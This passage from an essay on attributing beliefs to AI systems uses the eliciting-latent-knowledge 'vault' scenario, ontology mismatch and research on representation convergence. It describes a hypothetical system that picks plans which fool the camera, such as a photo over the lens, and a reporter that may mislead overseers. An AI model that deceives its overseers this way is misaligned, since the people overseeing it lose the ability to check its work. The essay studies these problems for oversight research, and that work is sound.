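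For the best models, a single stated probability also gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less informative, and their decisions depended more on the framing. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. Such a model might reject a favourable bet on something it gave a 60% probability, yet still have a coherent hidden state that could predict its decisions.

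Unlike Davidson's interpreter, Smolin and Wilder did not use the true answers to infer z, so a model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could still get a perfect score. They used the true answers in a separate check. If z captures the belief behind a decision, the decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill once we know z. This nearly held for capable models, with average violations below 5% in relative terms.

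However, they took the meaning of the prompts for granted. A model that estimated whether a typical doctor would *diagnose* the disease could give equally coherent answers, and the method would label its estimate as a belief about the disease. A simple formula that calculated risk from a patient's age and blood pressure and applied the threshold in each prompt would also do very well. People who think belief requires more than predictable behaviour can therefore accept all the results without attributing beliefs to the model.

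### Role-play and changing contexts

The prompts in the experiments also told the models what to aim for, an advantage we often lack. If we know two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third, but Smith and colleagues argue that we often know neither the beliefs nor the desires of a language model. We can be fairly sure that an animal moving towards food wants to eat, but we have much less idea what a chatbot wants, if it wants anything.

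In one test, the prompt casts a language model as a secret agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but also described itself snapping to attention and keeping a calm face. It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, and an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying to the audience. When researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI researcher. When they told it on these prompts that it could stop role-playing and asked about itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

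Smith and colleagues told Gemini, in its initial instructions, that it was Qwen, a language model from another company. Gemini then kept identifying itself as Qwen under ordinary questioning, though strong evidence or special prompts could make it stop. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which is some evidence that it wasn't just following instructions. The researchers think the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, we can't show that a model is lying just because it contradicts what it said in another conversation.

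It would be useful to compare what a model says with what it does, as we do when we catch people lying. But a chatbot's only actions are its words, so when it contradicts itself, we may not know which statement expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that also take actions, such as running software, although it can still be hard to tell why a model acted as it did.

The vault's system takes actions, but they don't settle what it believes about the diamond. Suppose it chooses the plan that ends with a photo over the lens. We could say that it wants the diamond to be safe and mistakenly believes the plan protects it, or that it wants a good picture and knows the diamond will be gone. The second explanation is more plausible because we built the system to search for good-looking videos. But this also means that its beliefs about where the diamond is affect its choice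 of plan only when the diamond's location affects the picture.

We can learn more by getting further forecasts from the predictor. If we add an action that removes the photo and the predictor forecasts that the camera will show an empty pedestal, this is good behavioural evidence that it represents the theft. But we have to think of removing the photo, and a perfect glass copy would look the same afterwards.

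### Whose belief is it?

If Gemini believes in one conversation that it is Qwen and in another that it is Gemini, it seems wrong to attribute both beliefs to the network. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists Chalmers's candidates for what we are talking to, which include the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy of the model spread across several machines, and the *thread* that makes up one conversation.

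In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation thread and its memory. The hardware is a poor candidate because one machine can serve many conversations and one conversation can move between machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is a single cart even though it may run on computers around the world. Chalmers calls a state a "quasi-belief" if we can attribute it from behaviour without deciding whether it is a real belief. Congdon objects that we will eventually need to know whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. We may need to know this for some purposes, but not to predict what a model will do.

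Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the conversation. They had two language models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. They also inferred z from answers that followed one piece of reasoning and used it to predict answers that followed another. These predictions were usually better than chance, but worse than when all the answers followed the same reasoning. The network seems to supply a shared starting point, and its beliefs about a case then change as it reasons. It may therefore be best to attribute a lasting belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to the network, and a judgement about a particular patient to the conversation.

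Lewis's later work suggests that we may need to consider both. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he wrote that he had stated his problem too individualistically, because the facts about others of Karl's kind also matter. For a language model, the relevant kind isn't obvious. It could be every conversation with the same network, or only those in which the network plays the same character.

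A character, or *persona*, can also outlast a conversation, since a developer can give a chatbot the same one in every conversation. And one conversation can contain several characters with conflicting beliefs. We could test whether a belief belongs to the persona by asking about the same patient in and out of character. If the z inferred from one set of answers didn't predict the other set, we would have reason to attribute the belief to the persona rather than to the network or the whole conversation. If it did, the persona might have the same belief as the network.

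The vault's predictor only forecasts video, so we don't have to ask which character its forecasts belong to. But we might build the reporter from a language model, which could answer our questions as a security guard would. Its answers and the bets it accepted could all be consistent with a single degree of belief that the diamond was safe, but that belief could be the guard's rather than the predictor's.

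## What if the model's concepts do not match ours?

A reporter that imitates a security guard at least gives answers about a diamond as we understand it, but the predictor may not have that concept. We have assumed so far, much as Friedl and colleagues do in their proofs, that some state of the predictor, or some combination of states, stands for exactly what we mean by "diamond". But training favours whatever categories help the predictor to forecast the video, and these may differ from ours. Researchers call this an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model distinguishes. When there is a mismatch, even a reporter that translates the predictor's categories into ours as well as possible can mislead us.

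### Jade in 1763

Suppose the year is 1763 and the vault protects a lump of jadeite. People use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but nobody will discover this for another century. The predictor has separate states for the two minerals, and it predicts that a plan will turn the lump into nephrite by some chemical process. The owners ask whether the jade will still be in the vault.

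"Yes" is correct in their terms because they call both minerals jade. The right dictionary therefore pairs "jade" with a combination of states that covers either one. But suppose the stone's value to them depends on its being jadeite, although they don't know this. They would have wanted to hear about the change, but the correct answer leaves it out.

The reporter was trained properly. It reads the right states, and no photo has fooled the teacher. It has reached the first of the three grades of the problem but not the second, because it doesn't report what its answer omits. We can't avoid the difficulty by asking only clear questions, because this one would have seemed perfectly clear in 1763. A relation without symmetries can single out one dictionary, but that doesn't help either, because even the right dictionary merges the two minerals.

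### Warning the questioner

One proposed remedy is for the reporter to warn people when its answer depends on a distinction they haven't made. It would work as follows:

1. List the ways in which people might refine their vocabulary, in enough detail to capture everything relevant that the predictor represents. "Jade" might come to mean jadeite, nephrite or either. Each refinement can have a weight for how likely people are to adopt it.
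2. For each possible answer, find how probable the predictor takes it to be under each refinement.
3. Calculate the variance of these probabilities, which is their average squared distance from the mean.
4. If the variance is low, average the probabilities for each answer and give the answer with the highest average.
5. If it is high, give the best answer in the existing vocabulary, with a warning that it glosses over something beyond people's current concepts.

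Suppose the predictor gives a 100% chance that the lump will turn into nephrite, a 50% chance that a thief will try to steal it, and a 98% chance that nobody will succeed. We give a 50% chance that people will go on using "jade" for both minerals, and a 25% chance each that they will restrict it to nephrite or to jadeite. The table shows the probability of "yes" under each refinement.

| Question | Either mineral | Nephrite only | Jadeite only | Average | Variance |
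|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be jade in the vault? | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.735 | 0.18 |
| Will this lump be in the vault? | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Will a thief try to steal it? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the reporter warns whenever the variance is above 0.05, it warns only about the first question. The predictor is much less certain about the thief, but that uncertainty is about what will happen, not about what "jade" means.

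The result depends heavily on the weights. If there were only a 1% chance that people would restrict "jade" to jadeite, the variance would be about 0.01 and the owners would get no warning, however much the difference mattered to them. Without the weights, the owners would get too many warnings, because any change affects the answer under some refinement. If a cleaner moves the lump by an inch, for example, the answer changes for anyone who reserves "jade" for stones that have never moved. We could allow only refinements that follow natural properties, in Lewis's sense, but some natural differences will not matter to the owners either.

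A more serious objection is that a very capable predictor would trigger the warning constantly. If we ask 100 questions about each plan, and each question has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the warning, about one plan in ten will come with a warning. If the chance per question rises to 3%, about 95% of plans will. The warnings would be most frequent where the predictor's understanding goes furthest beyond ours, which is where we most want to use it. We could ignore the warnings and trust the system, but then we would no longer be overseeing it. If we rejected every plan that came with a warning, the system might do little that human experts couldn't do themselves.

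A warning would be more useful if it described the difference in terms people already understand. Nephrite is less dense than jadeite, so the reporter could output a warning that the stone will become about a tenth lighter for its size. The owners could weigh other pieces of jade, find that there are two kinds, and decide whether they care which one they own. Such a warning is possible only when the difference has effects that people can observe or describe.

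### Why the reporter should not refine our words for us

The reporter could avoid all these warnings by working out how people will eventually refine their vocabulary and answering in the refined version, but this fails, as a contrived example shows. Suppose people do not yet distinguish moonshine from water, so the vault's owners call the bottle of moonshine inside it a bottle of water. The predictor foresees a robber replacing it with a bottle of H₂O, and the owners ask whether there is a bottle of water in the vault.

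| What is in the vault | Answer in the owners' vocabulary | Answer in the refined vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| The original bottle | yes | no |
| The robber's bottle | yes | yes |

Each of the four answers is true in its own vocabulary. But owners who don't know that the reporter has changed the meaning of "water" will think their bottle is missing while it is safe, and will think it is safe after the robber has taken it. The reporter's sentences look like the owners' own, but the owners would need a second reporter to interpret them. The choice of refinement also depends on what people value. A community that cared mainly about the drink might have kept the word "water" for it and given H₂O another name.

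It would be safer to add a new word and leave the old one unchanged. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn. As a first step, they add words to a language model by training a vector for each, without changing the model's weights. One word controls the length of the model's answers, and another stands for the model's own concept of a good answer.

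Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would protect researchers from seeing what they expect to see. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation in a network that matched the sentiment of texts fairly well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the network's version of sentiment its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours, but researchers would still have to work out how.

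### When a word refers to two things

By 1763, people had applied "jade" to pieces of both minerals, so it is reasonable to say the word covered both. Past usage does not always settle what a word covers. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field gives the example of "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. Relativity distinguishes an object's proper mass, which does not depend on its motion, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that the Newtonian word does not determinately refer to either quantity but "partially refers" to both.

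An object with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg when it moves at 60% of the speed of light. Newtonian physicists held that an object's mass does not change when it moves, which is true only of proper mass. They also held that momentum is mass times velocity, which at high speeds is true only of relativistic mass. So whether we take their word "mass" to mean proper mass or relativistic mass, one of these claims is false.

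When a word has two readings, we can count a sentence that uses it as true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise as neither. "Mass", for example, can mean proper mass or relativistic mass. For a car with a proper mass of 1,000 kg travelling at 30 metres per second, the two differ by about five billionths of a gram, so "The car's mass is over 900 kg" is true on both readings. "Mass does not change with motion" is neither true nor false, because it is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass.

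Proper mass is a stable property of an object and has the same value for every observer, which is a good reason for later physicists to use "mass" to mean proper mass. It is less clear that earlier physicists already used the word that way, since nothing they measured required them to choose between meanings.

Lewis accepts this kind of indeterminacy, which he calls moderate because the rival interpretations have much in common. He distinguishes it from the radical kind in Putnam's argument, where "diamond" might refer to a pedestal or a number. More constraints on reference can rule out the pedestal, but they may never determine which of the two masses is meant.

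Suppose a predictor had separate states for the two masses, and a Newtonian teacher trained a reporter using only slow objects. Both dictionaries would fit the teacher's answers, and no fact about what the teacher meant would single out one as intended. The proposed warning would work well here, because the reporter could answer questions about cars as usual and warn the teacher only when an object moved fast enough for the two dictionaries to give different answers.

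### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

We would need fewer warnings if networks tended to develop the same concepts as we do. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they become more capable, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In one test, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image network's activations and compared them with the nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model. The better the language model, the more neighbours matched.

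*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger version of the idea to translate between the embeddings of different networks, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The method was given a million embeddings from each of two networks, with no texts in common. It learns to map both kinds of embedding into a shared space and back out again. It is trained to make translated embeddings hard to tell apart from real ones, return to their starting point when translated back, and keep their similarities to one another.

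To test a translation, the researchers compared it with the second network's embeddings of 8,192 texts. For networks built on different underlying language models, the nearest embedding was the right one 82–100% of the time, while comparing the untranslated embeddings did no better than chance. The method needed all its parts to work this well; without the requirement to preserve similarities, for example, accuracy for one pair of networks fell from 91% to about zero.

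This is impressive evidence that the pattern of similarities among a network's states can be distinctive enough to match them with another network's states without a starting dictionary. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) notes that similar methods can extract bilingual dictionaries without labelled examples. He explains that a network's vector for "dog" need not resemble a dog, as long as the vectors for many words are related to each other much as the things they represent are. He takes this as support only for *weak* reference, which connects words to some other representation of the world, such as an image network's, and not for strong reference, which would connect them to the world itself.

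#### What the critics found

Later work has cast doubt on how similar the networks are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when their activations are unrelated. One reason is that more activations produce more chance similarities. Another is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance.

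To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random picture, and repeat the comparison many times. They find a threshold τ that few of the shuffled scores exceed, usually no more than 5%. If the real score s is above τ, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

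You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure compares small groups and ignores exact distances, while the overall measures cover the whole collection and depend on quantities such as distances. To separate these differences, they link all the items into one tree for each network, with the shortest possible total length, and count the links that two networks' trees share. This count covers the whole collection but ignores link lengths. On this measure, networks still became more alike as they grew. When the researchers also required the distances to match closely, the trend weakened for both small groups and the whole collection.

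The most damaging result for our purposes is that image networks and language models agree little on fine distinctions. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. An image network and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 items, but 0.8% with 15 million. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still shared 35–62% in the larger collections, so the drop is not just an effect of size. For a picture of a car, for instance, the nearest neighbours in an image network might be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model might be captions about the same make.

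When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew, so the networks agree on broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but it levelled off at 100–250 words, well below the agreement between two image networks. The original trend also levelled off for recent language models when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

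Agreement on broad categories would not have helped the owners of the jade, because two networks could both classify the lump as a carved green stone and still differ on whether jadeite and nephrite belong in the same category.

### Alignment on unfamiliar matters

The evidence for alignment comes mostly from pictures and texts that people already understand, but we most need a reporter for material we don't understand. Jha and colleagues tested whether a match carries over to new material by training their translators on ordinary questions and Wikipedia text, then applying them to medical records. For networks built on different language models, the nearest embedding was the right one only 1–60% of the time. They regard this as good transfer, and it is far better than guessing among 8,192 records. But a translator that picks the wrong record at least 40% of the time would be a poor guide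 to what a network represents about a particular patient.

Even perfect alignment would not show what the shared states represent. If a state responds to diamonds and a few glass copies, it could represent "diamond" or "diamond or glass copy". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that alignment cannot solve it, since a second network may respond to the copies in the same way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that networks align but rejects the claim that this reveals a reality more fundamental than their data.

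Alignment can still give us evidence about unfamiliar concepts. If several predictors, trained on different vaults with different cameras, all developed separate states for two kinds of jade, we would have good reason to think the distinction helps with forecasting and is not an accident of one network's training. We could then look for the difference ourselves. But the predictors might share a false belief about one of the kinds, especially if their training data had the same gaps.

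### Teaching people a network's concepts

We could try to learn networks' concepts instead of waiting for them to develop ours. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, which became better than any person at chess by playing against itself. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could be read from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never been trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that people did not have.

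AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one and looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations in the better and worse continuations. The weighted sum then measures something that the preferred plan has more of. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) They kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in grandmasters' games, and that helped another AI system to learn from examples.

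They then gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters found more of its preferred moves in positions based on the same concepts. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying, and they describe this one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

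So people can learn to use at least some of a network's concepts without having words for them. But this was a small study with some of the best players in the world, and many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The grandmasters also had good reason to trust AlphaZero's moves because it wins games, while people have no similar record for a vault system if they cannot check whether it succeeded.

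It is also uncertain whether such teaching can keep up. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems surpass us, since by definition we don't yet know how to do what they can. But surpassing us need not require new concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that a system can also outperform people through computing power alone, or by reasoning in new ways with knowledge we already have. A predictor might foresee a theft that we miss simply because it can follow more steps than we can, and a reporter could then describe the theft in ordinary English. Where the predictor does use a new concept, examples might teach people to recognise it, as the owners of the jade could learn to sort jadeite from nephrite, though they would still have to find out which of the two they wanted to keep.
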